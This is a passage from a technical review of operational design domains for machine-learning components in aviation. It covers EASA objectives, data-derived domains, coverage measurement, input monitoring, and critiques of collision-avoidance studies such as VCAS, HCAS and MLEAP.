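where xᵢ is the recorded value and σᵢ sets the width of the bell. The function equals 1 at the record and falls to about 0.61 at a distance of one width. Records with close neighbours get wide bells, which bridge the gaps between them. Isolated records get narrow ones, so a stray measurement adds little to the region.

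The tool combines the N functions into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two records each contribute 0.5 at some point and the others contribute nothing, the score there is 0.75. A point belongs to the derived ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers can also supply points they know are outside the ODD, and the tool then shrinks the most influential bells until those points score below a chosen limit.

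The records set aside at the start determine the threshold. If there are 999 and the engineers accept that 1% of genuine conditions may fall outside the derived ODD, the tool uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. The chance that a new genuine record scores lower is then at most 1%, provided the new record comes from the same conditions as the others. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions fall inside the derived ODD.

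### Tests on artificial shapes and collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. They scored accuracy as the area shared by the derived and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

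| True shape | autoSAFE | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull does badly on the discs because it fills the space between them. It scores well on the ring only because the hole is small. Some standard statistical methods ranked points slightly more accurately than autoSAFE on these shapes. autoSAFE is attractive for certification mainly because the same records always produce the same region, regardless of their order.

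More parameters made the task harder. With 1,000 records in five dimensions and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the tool wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6% of outside points across three domains, including the five-dimensional one.

In the aviation test, Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, then checked a million further points for each against the known ODD. They calibrated the threshold to exclude at most 10% of genuine records.

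| Result at the calibrated threshold | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted points that were in the known ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points in the known ODD that the tool accepted | 59% | 46% |

The tool therefore made few false claims but missed about half of the domain. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the records, which do not cover large parts of the known ODD. That explanation is plausible, but it exposes the main weakness of deriving a domain from data. The data alone cannot show whether a region with no records is impossible, like a take-off at 15,000 feet, or whether nobody has flown there yet.

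The known ODDs in this test were also boxes with no dependencies between parameters. The test could therefore show whether the tool stayed within known ranges, but not whether it could find an unknown rule connecting two parameters, and finding such rules is the main reason for using data. A separate test provides better evidence. Christensen and colleagues cut a hole in the VCAS domain by treating all states within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of the closest approach as outside the ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in the hole, while autoSAFE accepted only 4.2%, or 0.55% when given records from the hole as counterexamples.

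That hole contains the most dangerous encounters. Recordings of a working collision-avoidance system would rarely include them, so an ODD derived from such recordings could leave out the moments when pilots need the system most.

The derived region can also omit limits that exist in the data. Every intruder in the VCAS records flew level, so its vertical rate never varied and the tool dropped that parameter. Taken by itself, the derived region sets no limit on how fast an intruder may climb, although the data include no climbing intruders. The HCAS records cover only own speeds of about 498 to 515 knots, while the OD of PYCASX allows speeds up to 600 knots. The tool also treats bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only two degrees.

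Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that do not. They have not tested how well the method works when records are mislabelled or when conditions change between development and service. They present it as a supplement to expert knowledge, mainly for areas where experts know little.

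### Whether EASA would accept a domain defined from data

Werner and colleagues were unsure whether EASA would accept such an ODD, and the question remains open. In Issue 02, EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for data of adequate quality, which suggests that the ODD should come first. But EASA does not explicitly rule out starting from data, and its call to refine the OD leaves room for limits that engineers discover in measurements.

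A more serious obstacle is circularity, which also affects distributions taken from collected data. Under objective DM-08, the applicant must confirm that both the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, but an ODD derived from those data sets would agree with them no matter what they left out. Christensen and colleagues accept that their method cannot by itself establish that an ODD is appropriate without an independent description for comparison. They list several EASA objectives to which the method could contribute, but do not claim compliance with any of them.

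EASA's draft Issue 03 has counterparts, with new numbers, to the objectives on defining the ODD and verifying the data, but the wording could change.

Until EASA settles the matter, an applicant could define the outer limits from the OD and use data to look for dependencies within them. Experts would then review any mismatches between the limits and the data. If a combination of conditions is within the limits but absent from the data, they would have to decide whether it is impossible or whether the data team should collect it. If a recorded combination is outside the limits, either the record is wrong or the aircraft has flown in conditions that the OD does not cover.

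## Using the operational design domain to select data and monitor inputs

Once engineers have set the limits and dependencies of an operational design domain (ODD), they can use it to plan data collection and to monitor inputs in flight.

### From parameters to data requirements

Under objective DA-04, EASA expects the applicant to write data quality requirements alongside the ODD. For each type of data that represents an ODD parameter, the applicant specifies the accuracy, resolution, format, origin, label quality, protection against corruption, and how long the data will remain valid. The requirements also cover how complete and representative the data set must be as a whole. Under DM-01, the applicant then identifies sources and collects data according to the ODD and these requirements.

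Even a resolution requirement can decide whether a data set is usable. Suppose the data team for VCAS, the network that chooses vertical advisories in PYCASX, needs examples for every 30-foot band of relative altitude from −1,500 to 1,500 feet. If both aircraft in the recordings had older transponders, which report altitude in steps of 100 feet, relative altitude could take only 31 values in that range. At least 69 of the 100 bands would stay empty, however many encounters the team recorded.

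DA-04 also covers the independence of the three data sets. Engineers fit the model to the training data, tune settings such as the number of layers on the validation data, and keep the test data for measuring performance. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. But two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart during the same landing are separate data points with almost the same content, so a model trained on one will probably do well on the other. EASA's definition of independence therefore also includes some statistical independence. Engineers can get closer to this by simply putting all the data from each flight in the same set.

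If flights do not supply enough examples, the applicant may add simulated ones or alter existing ones, for instance by rotating or cropping images. EASA prefers real test data but accepts synthetic data as a supplement, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD as densely as the requirements specify. It is representative if the conditions in it occur about as often as they do in operation.

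Suppose one approach in 100,000 is to a snow-covered runway with a low sun ahead. A representative set of 10,000 images for a runway detector would probably contain no such approach, so it would be incomplete. If the data team added 100 images of these approaches, they would make up about 1% of the data, compared with 0.001% of actual approaches.

EASA asks for both properties in all three data sets without explaining how to reconcile them. For the test set, engineers can collect data for completeness and then weight the error rate under each condition by its expected share in service. The 100 snow images then give a rough error rate for that condition without distorting the overall figure. This weighting requires the distributions, which are mostly blank in the PYCASX tables.

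EASA suggests checking representativeness with standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, that compare a parameter's values in the data with the expected distribution. It advises applicants to set the requirements for these tests first, because otherwise they could choose whichever test the data passed.

Testing a data set one parameter at a time can fail to reveal missing combinations. Suppose half of all approaches are to wet runways and half are into a low sun, independently of each other. A set with 5,000 images of wet runways under a high sun and 5,000 of dry runways under a low sun matches both shares exactly. But it has no images of wet runways under a low sun, although a quarter of all approaches combine the two conditions.

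### Counting the combinations

One of EASA's suggestions for checking completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into bins. Every combination of bins forms a cell, and engineers count the examples in each cell. With ten parameters and five bins for each, the number of cells is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, or about 9.8 million.

Even if every combination were equally likely, random collection would need about 163 million examples on average to put at least one in every cell. At one example per flight, collecting them would take roughly four years of all the world's airline flights. An eleventh parameter with five bins would increase the number of cells to nearly 49 million.

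The number of combinations is much smaller if engineers only require every pair of parameters to be covered. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. However, this weaker check could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as wet concrete, a low sun and worn markings.

Stefani and colleagues measured coverage for VCAS, using 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier work. They divided relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32 and the remaining time into 60. With nine possible values for the previous advisory, this gives 55,296,000 cells. They then reduced the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory to a single bin each, which left 192,000 cells.

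| Cells counted | Total | With at least one example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells after the reduction | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Without infeasible and non-critical cells | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The data set was large enough, but its rows were unevenly spread across the cells. If the 1.97 million rows were evenly distributed, each of the 192,000 cells would hold about ten. Instead, each filled cell holds about 300 on average, probably because successive moments of one encounter are so similar. The constraints also remove about 69% of the filled cells. More data of the same kind would therefore help little. Stefani and colleagues had not designed the original scenarios for coverage, but their method lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to create new scenarios.

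Measuring coverage over the reduced set of 192,000 cells understates the gap in the data. Every intruder in the scenarios flies level, so even 100% coverage would provide no evidence about climbing or descending intruders, which are inside the ODD. Stefani and colleagues merged the previous advisories because these advisories do not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the right advisory can depend on the previous one, since reversing a climb is different from starting a descent. The data fill at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million cells.

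A cell counts as covered if it contains a single example, whether or not the model's output was correct, so Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as "necessary but not sufficient for safety". Their method also gives the same weight to a cell whose conditions occur daily as to one whose conditions may never occur. It does not yet handle purely categorical parameters, such as airspace class.

### Six categories of data

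Kaakai and colleagues sort data into six categories by where a point lies relative to a domain and whether it belongs there. The examples below use the take-off model's domain, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at a limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
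| Corner case | Two or more parameters at a limit | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude is 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft |

Kaakai and colleagues' paper defines a corner case as having "at least one" extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case too. Their example requires two or more, and the table uses that requirement to keep the categories distinct.

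However, the stricter definition leaves out some corners. If a sloping limit cuts off the impossible combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, it creates two new corners, each with only one parameter at the end of its range. Testers should include these points too. The removed combination is an infeasible corner case, which Kaakai and colleagues treat as a kind of outlier.

A point's category depends on the domain. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the constituent, whose domain extends down to that altitude. A test report that lists "outliers" should therefore name the domain used to classify them.

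EASA defines edge and corner cases by rarity instead. In an edge case, one parameter has a value that seldom occurs, and in a corner case at least two do. Take-offs near sea level are common, so Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues but probably not for EASA. A take-off from El Alto is inside the altitude range but rare, so it is probably an edge case for EASA but not for Kaakai and colleagues. Testers need both kinds, because a model can fail at the limits of its data or wherever it has few examples. To identify EASA's kind, they need to know how the parameter values are distributed.

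Inliers are hard to find because they look like good data. In the example, a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. If the error gets into the training data, the model may learn to produce a control setting at 2,000 feet that is right only at 20,000. In EASA's example, someone records a temperature of 15°F, about −9°C, as 15°C. The recorded value looks mild and passes any reasonable range check. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing dissimilar inputs. A satellite altitude of about 20,000 feet would expose the scaling error.

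### The missing air temperature

An inlier contains a wrong number, but in a novelty every number may be right.

In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the engineers describe the take-off domain by altitude and Mach number alone. They either ignore air temperature or assume that aircraft will always take off in air like that in which they collected the training data. But sound travels faster in warm air, so a speed that is Mach 0.3 in the training conditions is a lower Mach number on a warmer day, 0.225 in the example. The model receives Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet, an ordinary input, and gives the response it learned for that point. The response is wrong because the aircraft is flying as fast as it would at Mach 0.3 in the training conditions.

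The Mach figures are only notional. At constant true airspeed, Mach number is inversely proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so the two temperatures would have to satisfy

T(warm) ÷ T(training) = (0.3 ÷ 0.225)² ≈ 1.78.

Absolute temperature would have to rise by about 78%, from the standard temperature of about −13°C at 14,000 feet to about 190°C. On a day 30°C above standard, Mach 0.3 would fall only to about 0.284.

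A realistic difference in temperature can still matter. If two aircraft take off without wind at the same pressure altitude, one in standard conditions and one in air 30°C warmer, the one in warmer air is moving about 6% faster over the ground when it reaches the same Mach number. Even with equal acceleration, it has used about 12% more runway, and hot air usually reduces engine thrust as well. A model that predicts whether an aircraft can still stop on the runway should treat the two cases differently, but its altitude and Mach number inputs are the same in both.

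### Why ODD monitoring misses a novelty

Under objective EXP-05, EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. For the take-off model, the range check is a function of the two listed parameters:

m(altitude, Mach) = inside or outside.

The monitor m receives the same altitude and speed for the cold take-off and the hot one, so its output must be the same for both. If it rejected the hot take-off, it would also reject the cold one, for which the engineers trained the model. More accurate altitude and speed sensors would not help, because the monitor would need the temperature to distinguish the two take-offs. It does not check the temperature because nobody listed it.

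Kaakai and colleagues reason that if a monitor could detect such data, engineers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. This is nearly true by definition, and it applies only to monitors that check the listed parameters. A system can sometimes detect the effects of a novelty instead. If the model's output is outside a plausible range, the system can block it or switch to another function. EASA has separate objectives for monitoring the model's outputs (EXP-06) and its level of confidence (EXP-07). Neither kind of monitoring would necessarily help in the temperature example, where the output is plausible for the input the model received and nothing in that input should lower the model's confidence.

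Monitoring the distribution might reveal the problem, but only over many flights. Suppose the ODD for a runway detector specifies that 5% of approaches are into a low sun, but 12 of 100 recorded approaches are. If the 5% figure were right, the chance of seeing 12 or more would be about 0.4%, so the engineers should investigate. The aircraft has already made those approaches by then, so a distribution check mainly informs engineers on the ground, whereas a range check can trigger a response in flight. Under EXP-08, the system records the monitoring results, which the applicant can use to look for drift.

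For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues put most weight on finding the right parameters before training.

### Which layer responds

Kaakai and colleagues assign inputs to layers as for the altitude strip below sea level. The constituent handles inputs outside the model's domain without using the model, and the surrounding subsystem handles inputs outside the constituent's domain.

They also suggest that the subsystem could detect inputs outside the model's domain. The engineers who build the subsystem would then need the model's limits as well as the constituent's. If a supplier delivered only the constituent's ODD, these engineers would not know the take-off model's lower limit of 0 feet.

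Testing may show that the model performs poorly on particular inputs or in particular regions, even inside its domain. Kaakai and colleagues suggest detecting these inputs and switching to another function. The table combines their suggestions for each category.

| Category | During development | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Train and test the model | Use another function where tests found the model weak |
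| Edge and corner cases | Test the model's behaviour at the limits | Watch for extreme values and have a fallback ready |
| Outlier | Exclude it from training and check whether the domain should include it | Keep it from the model and use another function |
| Inlier | Find and remove data errors | Compare dissimilar inputs |
| Novelty | Look for missing parameters | Block or replace implausible outputs |

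In-service data may also lead engineers to revise the domain itself.

### Turning an ODD into a monitor

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Torens and colleagues automated most of the work of turning an ODD into a monitor. Their main example is the drone that looks for people on its landing site. An engineer enters the ODD's limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A program translates the file into RTLola, a language for checking streams of data. Each limit becomes a trigger that reports when the limit is violated. The engineer can also add warning limits, such as 25 and 45 metres for an ODD that runs from 20 to 50 metres.

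Torens and colleagues ran the monitor on logs from real drone flights, and it reported a violation of the altitude limits. In a second test, a script steered a simulated Boeing 737 out of the ODD of a component that detects other aircraft, while the simulator logged the flight five times a second. They consider the approach validated in both cases, but they give no rates of missed violations or false alarms. Both tests used recorded logs, so the monitor has not yet been used to protect a component during flight.

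Matching the ODD's parameters to the recorded measurements was harder, and engineers still do it by hand. The ODD gives the drone's altitude in metres above the ground, but the log gives it in millimetres above sea level. The published monitor's limits of 200 and 230 metres imply that the ground is 180 metres above sea level, so they would be wrong at a site with a different elevation.

Torens and colleagues suggest treating the first altitude in each log as zero. This works only if the drone lands at the same height it took off from. If the landing site is a roof 15 metres higher, a drone 30 metres above its starting point is only 15 metres above the roof. That is below the ODD's minimum of 20 metres, but the monitor would report no violation.

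The pitch and roll values raise a similar concern. They appear to come from a log of attitude setpoints, the angles that the autopilot commands. If a gust tilted the drone by 15 degrees while the command stayed at 5 degrees, the monitor would again miss the violation.

The ODD in the 737 example allows only 10 degrees of roll either way. Airliners commonly bank about 25 degrees in a turn, so the detector would be outside its ODD during many ordinary turns. An accurate monitor would then switch the detector off so often that pilots could hardly rely on it.

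Some conditions cannot be measured directly. Torens and colleagues give cloudiness and urban surroundings as examples, and expect that monitors may need external weather data. They conclude that if no sensor can establish whether a condition holds, the system cannot safely use the component. The same applies when a sensor fails. A monitor therefore needs a third result, "unknown", which the system should treat like "outside".

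In a later abstract, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a framework that would combine ODD modelling, scenario generation, coverage and monitoring. It includes a simulator that can produce rain, snow, fog and different levels of daylight, but they report no results yet.

### Choosing between components

When conditions fall outside one component's ODD, another component may be able to take over. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose a selector to manage this. They treat an ODD as a set of constraints that must all hold. At each step, the selector determines which states could come next. It then activates enough components that at least one will be inside its ODD whichever state follows, provided a suitable component exists.

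The first example is a drone with two altimeters. A LiDAR altimeter, which uses a laser, is valid from 0 to 30 metres, and a GPS altimeter is valid from 15 to 1,000 metres. The drone's altitude changes by at most 5 metres per step, so from 30 metres it could next be at 25, 30 or 35 metres. A basic version of the selector would switch on both altimeters, but the optimised version switches on only GPS, which covers all three altitudes.

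The same method can choose between neural networks that detect people on the ground. One covers 0 to 20 metres and another covers 20 to 50 metres. Engineers could add a third for 40 to 60 metres without retraining or recertifying the first two. The selector is a small conventional program that they can verify by established methods.

However, the first two detectors' altitude ranges overlap only at 20 metres. With the same 5-metre steps, a drone at 20 metres could next be at 15 or 25 metres, and neither detector covers both altitudes, so both detectors would have to run. The selector is meant for drones that cannot run all their detectors at once, so this could defeat its purpose. If engineers could extend the second detector's ODD down to 15 metres, one detector at a time would be enough.

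The altimeters' ODDs leave a more serious gap. Besides the altitude limits, the LiDAR needs a battery charge above 40% and GPS needs one above 20%. If the drone comes in to land with 30% charge, the LiDAR is outside its ODD because of the battery, and GPS is outside its ODD below 15 metres. The drone then has no valid altimeter for the last 15 metres of its descent. Torens and colleagues do not notice this gap because their step-by-step table considers only altitude. The selector can guarantee a valid input only if one exists, so engineers have to check that the components' ODDs together cover the whole operational domain (OD).

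These results are calculations from assumed ranges. Torens and colleagues have not yet tested the selector in flight, and they assume that components start and stop instantly. The selector also depends on each ODD being complete. The detectors' ODDs list only altitude and speed, so the selector would still treat a detector's output as valid on a dark night.

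## Checking that the two descriptions are complete and consistent

An applicant has to check the operational design domain (ODD) before a data team spends money based on it. Under objective DA-07 of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the applicant validates the requirements for the ML constituent, including its ODD parameters and data requirements, along with its preliminary architecture. Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one, while verification comes later and checks that the design meets it.

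EASA expects experts in integrating the affected system and in developing the ML constituent to check that the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies are correct and complete. They also review any conditions that engineers have defined in words. The review should "ensure and maintain" consistency between the OD, the ODD and the constituent's functional requirements, so the experts reopen it if any of them changes.

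Systems engineers and machine-learning developers can each find faults that the other group would miss. The concept of operations for PYCASX requires pilots to check that an advisory is safe before they follow it, but the ODDs of both its networks fix the pilot's reaction time at zero. A machine-learning developer might accept this because earlier researchers also used zero, but a systems engineer would know that the delay matters, since two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots get 1.7 nautical miles nearer in five seconds.

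EASA considers requirements validation to be covered by traditional development methods and sets no pass mark for the review. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues, recommends an independent check using experts, the relevant standards and additional data sets. In its text on DA-07, EASA does not ask for reviewers who had no part in writing the ODD.

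### An order for the review

EASA lists what the experts should examine but does not specify an order. The order suggested here starts with tracing because reviewers must match two rows before they can compare them. It puts units before ranges because correcting a unit changes the range.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow each OD row to the ODD | A row has no counterpart, and nobody recorded why |
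| 2 | Follow each ODD row back to the OD, a sensor, the ConOps or a model input | A row has no origin |
| 3 | Compare units and definitions | One name covers two quantities, or a value is physically absurd |
| 4 | Compare ranges and dependencies | The ODD admits a combination that the OD excludes, or two limits contradict each other |
| 5 | Check each distribution and its source | The entry is blank, or comes from the data it is meant to judge |
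| 6 | Ask how anyone will know in service that the condition holds | No sensor, crew member or procedure can establish it |
| 7 | Compare the ODD with the functional requirements | The component must work where its ODD does not reach, or uses an input that has no row |

The drone that looks for people on its landing site would fail step 1. Torens and colleagues take its operating conditions from a model that includes wind, rain, snow, cloud, the sun's position, trees and buildings. The detector's ODD contains only altitude, speed, pitch and roll. They left out the rest to keep a demonstration simple, but an applicant would have to justify each omission.

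For step 5, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order of preference for the sources of a distribution. Engineers look first for representative real-world data, then for reference simulations, then for a physical reason to assume a particular distribution, and finally turn to expert knowledge or standards. If none of these works, they mark the distribution "undefined". A reviewer can then follow up the gap without wondering whether someone left the entry blank by mistake.

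Step 6 needs some judgement. The HCAS table lists no source for flight rules, and ADS-B messages have no field for an intruder's flight rules. This matters little in flight, because the ODD allows both instrument and visual rules, so a monitor has no flight rules to reject. The data team still needs a way to tell the two apart to show that it collected data for both.

### Two domains for the same task

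The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) includes a case study on ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft. The domain in the case study has six parameters. Werner and colleagues compare it with their own ODD for HCAS, the network in PYCASX that gives horizontal advice, and consider the MLEAP domain insufficient. They say their ODD has 16 parameters, but their table has 18 rows. They may have taken the figure from their VCAS table, which has 16 rows.

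All six MLEAP parameters have a counterpart in the HCAS table:

| Parameter | MLEAP | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 101 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Distance to intruder | 499 to 185,318 ft | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Angle to intruder | −3.14 to 3.14 rad | −180° to 180° |
| Intruder's relative heading | −3.14 to 3.14 rad | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | 50 to 1,200 (unit in doubt) | 0 to 600 kn |
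| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 (unit in doubt) | 0 to 600 kn |

Werner and colleagues reproduce the MLEAP domain with a caption that gives both speeds in feet per minute, which cannot be right. The maximum speed, 1,200 feet per minute, would be about 12 knots. Two aircraft approaching head-on at that speed would take 77 minutes to cover the domain's maximum distance, but the domain's time limit is 101 seconds. If the unit is feet per second, the maximum speed is 711 knots and the same approach takes 77 seconds.

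MathWorks, which makes engineering software, has an example using ACAS Xu networks that gives both speeds in feet per second, with the same upper limit of 1,200. Stefani and colleagues also use feet per second for HCAS. Feet per minute is the usual unit for climb rates, so it would be an easy mistake. The caption is from Werner and colleagues, so the error may not be MLEAP's. A reviewer should check MLEAP's own table of variables before asking the consortium for a correction.

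With the unit corrected, neither domain contains the other. The MLEAP domain extends to greater distances, times and speeds, while the HCAS domain includes shorter distances and lower own speeds. Werner and colleagues compare which parameters each domain includes, but not their ranges. The MLEAP angle limits also use 3.14 instead of π, which leaves a gap of about 0.2° directly behind the aircraft. A monitor that applied these limits exactly could reject an intruder there.

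The time parameter needs a clearer definition. The MLEAP Consortium calls it the time until loss of vertical separation, Werner and colleagues omit "vertical", and Stefani and colleagues describe it as the time to the closest point of approach. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 20 nautical miles apart, and closing at 1,200 knots. They have already lost vertical separation, so the time until they lose it is zero, but their closest approach is 60 seconds away. Both values are inside both domains, so a range check would not reveal that two teams had calculated different quantities.

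### What the additional rows do

The other 12 rows of the HCAS table have no counterpart in MLEAP's domain. Some exclude aircraft or encounters, and others fix an assumption.

| Additional rows | Effect |
|---|---|
| Type of each aircraft: aeroplane | Exclude helicopters and other aircraft |
| Own turn rate of at least 3° per second, reached at 1° per second² or more | Exclude aircraft that cannot carry out the advice as expected |
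| Horizontal acceleration of each aircraft: up to 1.5 g either way | Exclude more violent manoeuvres |
| Airspace class C, free route airspace | Fix the setting for data collection |
| Flight rules: instrument, visual | Exclude neither kind of flight, but require data on both |
| Pilot reaction time: 0 s | Fixes an immediate response |
| GPS inaccuracy of each aircraft: none | Fix perfect position data |

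The turn-rate rows are the strongest reason to use the longer list. At 450 knots, an aircraft that turns at 3° per second for 20 seconds ends up about 7,300 feet to the side of its original path. A second aircraft that turns at 1.5° per second for the same time moves about 3,900 feet to the side. Both can start with identical values for all six MLEAP parameters, so advice that works for the first may come too late for the second.

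Werner and colleagues also argue that specifying the distribution of turn-rate capability keeps the training data from consisting mostly of straight flight, but their table leaves that distribution blank. Filling it in would not ensure that the data include turns, because an aircraft capable of sharp turns may fly straight in every recording.

The rows that fix a value at zero make an assumption visible, so a reviewer can object to it, but they do not make the ODD more realistic. A six-parameter list might rest on the same assumption without anyone noticing.

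MLEAP's shorter list is easier to defend if its purpose was narrower. The consortium's objective for ACAS Xu is a model that completely fits the existing lookup tables. Aircraft type is not an input to those tables, so it does not affect how well a network copies them, though it does affect whether their advice suits a helicopter. MLEAP's six parameters are therefore closer to a domain for the ML model than to one for the whole constituent, and the two lists are not quite comparable.

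Both lists also omit the previous advisory, which the network needs. According to Stefani and colleagues, it is the last of the seven variables on which HCAS bases its advice, but they leave it out of their own ODD for simplicity. The previous advisory is arguably not an operating condition, because the system produces it, but the data set still has to cover it. A reader could not learn this from either the 18-row list or the six-row list.

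### How strong the evidence for the method is

Werner and colleagues report that their method completely fulfilled 72.2% of the requirements and partly fulfilled 27.7%. Their table lists 11 requirements, eight fulfilled completely and three partly, so the figures should be 72.7% and 27.3%. The reported percentages fit 13 and 5 out of 18, so they may come from an earlier, longer list.

The error is small, but the percentage also depends on how they divided EASA's objectives into requirements. They split the objectives on the ConOps (CO-04) and on functional decomposition (CO-06) into three requirements each, and rated all six as complete. If we count objectives instead, they fully meet two of the five in the table. They also planned to consider two architecture objectives, DA-06 and LM-01, which are missing from the results. DA-07 is in neither the results nor the list of objectives they planned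 to consider.

Werner and colleagues assessed their own method on a collision-avoidance system that members of the same group had built and run in a simulator. They call this a validation, but the case study ends when the ODDs are written, and they report no independent review of them. The case study shows that engineers can follow the steps and produce a detailed table. A better test would be to give the same ConOps to two teams, only one of which uses the method, and have outside experts look for omissions in both results. Werner and colleagues recommend trying the method on a use case that depends more on data and that existing standards do not yet govern.

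Their objection that MLEAP's domain gives no distributions also needs qualifying, because the MLEAP Consortium tabulates how samples are distributed over each of the six variables. Those tables describe existing data, so they cannot replace a statement of what the data should look like, but Werner and colleagues leave most of the distributions in their own table blank.

### Whether expert review can establish completeness

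Werner and colleagues call an OD complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute for its ConOps. Experts can confirm that each listed parameter matters and name some that are missing, but they cannot prove that nothing else is missing. To do that, they would need to compare the OD with a full list of relevant conditions, which is what they are trying to write.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Its first requirement is that test cases cover all essential scenarios in the original design. Aviation reviewers could use a similar standard and find an ODD complete with respect to a named ConOps, a set of standards and the searches they carried out. This finding is weaker than calling the ODD complete without qualification, but another reviewer could check it.

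Reviewers also need to know which conditions an ODD is meant to cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes the ODD concept as poorly defined, ranging from the conditions engineers ideally expect to those they can actually specify. A list limited to conditions engineers can specify may look complete only because it omits the ones they could not describe.

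A technique from software inspection could give a rough estimate of how many parameters the experts have missed. Suppose two teams list relevant parameters separately. One finds 20, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. Together they have found 23, so about one is probably missing. Experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. The teams should therefore come from different backgrounds.

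Automated methods still require experts. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. It then tested a range of methods on tables, images and speech. None of the methods isolated even a subset of those factors, and all of them needed rigorous expert analysis. The consortium still found the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. It also explains that an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what one wants to observe, and the experts do not have that knowledge.

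### What other data and software can add

An independent data set can contradict a stated range. In the HCAS ODD of Stefani and colleagues, the intruder flies at 845 to 868 feet per second, but the speeds in their simulation data span 4.7 times that interval. The recorded distances span 1.7 times the permitted range of 0 to 56,000 feet. The distance limit also conflicts with the rest of the ODD. With an own speed of 865 feet per second and up to 55 seconds remaining, a head-on encounter can start

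(865 + 868) × 55 ≈ 95,300 ft

apart. A reviewer could have found this conflict without any data.

A value can fall outside the stated range even when the ODD is correct. In the VCAS data, the recorded times cover an interval 3.7 times as long as the stated range, partly because the recordings continue after the aircraft have passed each other. Those records need a rule for when an encounter ends, and the range can stay as it is. Stefani and colleagues rate the intruder's speed "excellent", but they compare distributions only within the stated ranges, so the rating doesn't show whether the range itself is right.

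Data can also reveal a missing parameter. If two encounters have the same value for every listed parameter but need different advice, the list must be missing a parameter. Answers taken from the HCAS lookup tables would reveal that the previous advisory is missing, because the tables use it as an input. To discover that aircraft type is also missing, engineers would need records of real encounters, or simulations that model how different aircraft respond.

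Software is better suited to checking consistency. A short script could compare the network's inputs with the ODD's rows, count the rows, convert the units and flag blank cells. A constraint solver could look for points inside the ODD but outside the OD. In the modelling tool that Torens and colleagues use, engineers define an ODD by selecting part of the OD's permitted ranges, and they can change the OD only by editing the underlying model. This keeps the shared ranges consistent, but it does not cover parameters that engineers have to convert, such as relative altitude.

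The checks need checking too. Stefani and colleagues report that the chi-square test rejected every parameter, including the remaining time in VCAS, which closely matches its expected even spread. They attribute this to the size of the data set, because the chi-square statistic χ² grows with the number of rows n. They therefore use Cramér's V, which they define for this purpose as

V = √(χ² ÷ n).

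For the remaining time, the reported V is 0.0013. With at most 1.97 million rows, this means χ² is no more than about 3.3. A test with 100 bins rejects at the usual 5% level only when χ² is above about 123, so the reported V and the rejection cannot both be right.

Their calculation may also have divided by the number of bins minus one. In that case χ² could be as high as 330, which would explain the rejection, and every V based on 100 bins would be about ten times too small. V for the distance to the intruder in HCAS, which they give as 0.021 and rate "excellent", would then be about 0.21. On their scale that is only "moderate", and they recommend targeted sampling or some other mitigation at that level.

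## Passing the component's limits back to the aircraft level

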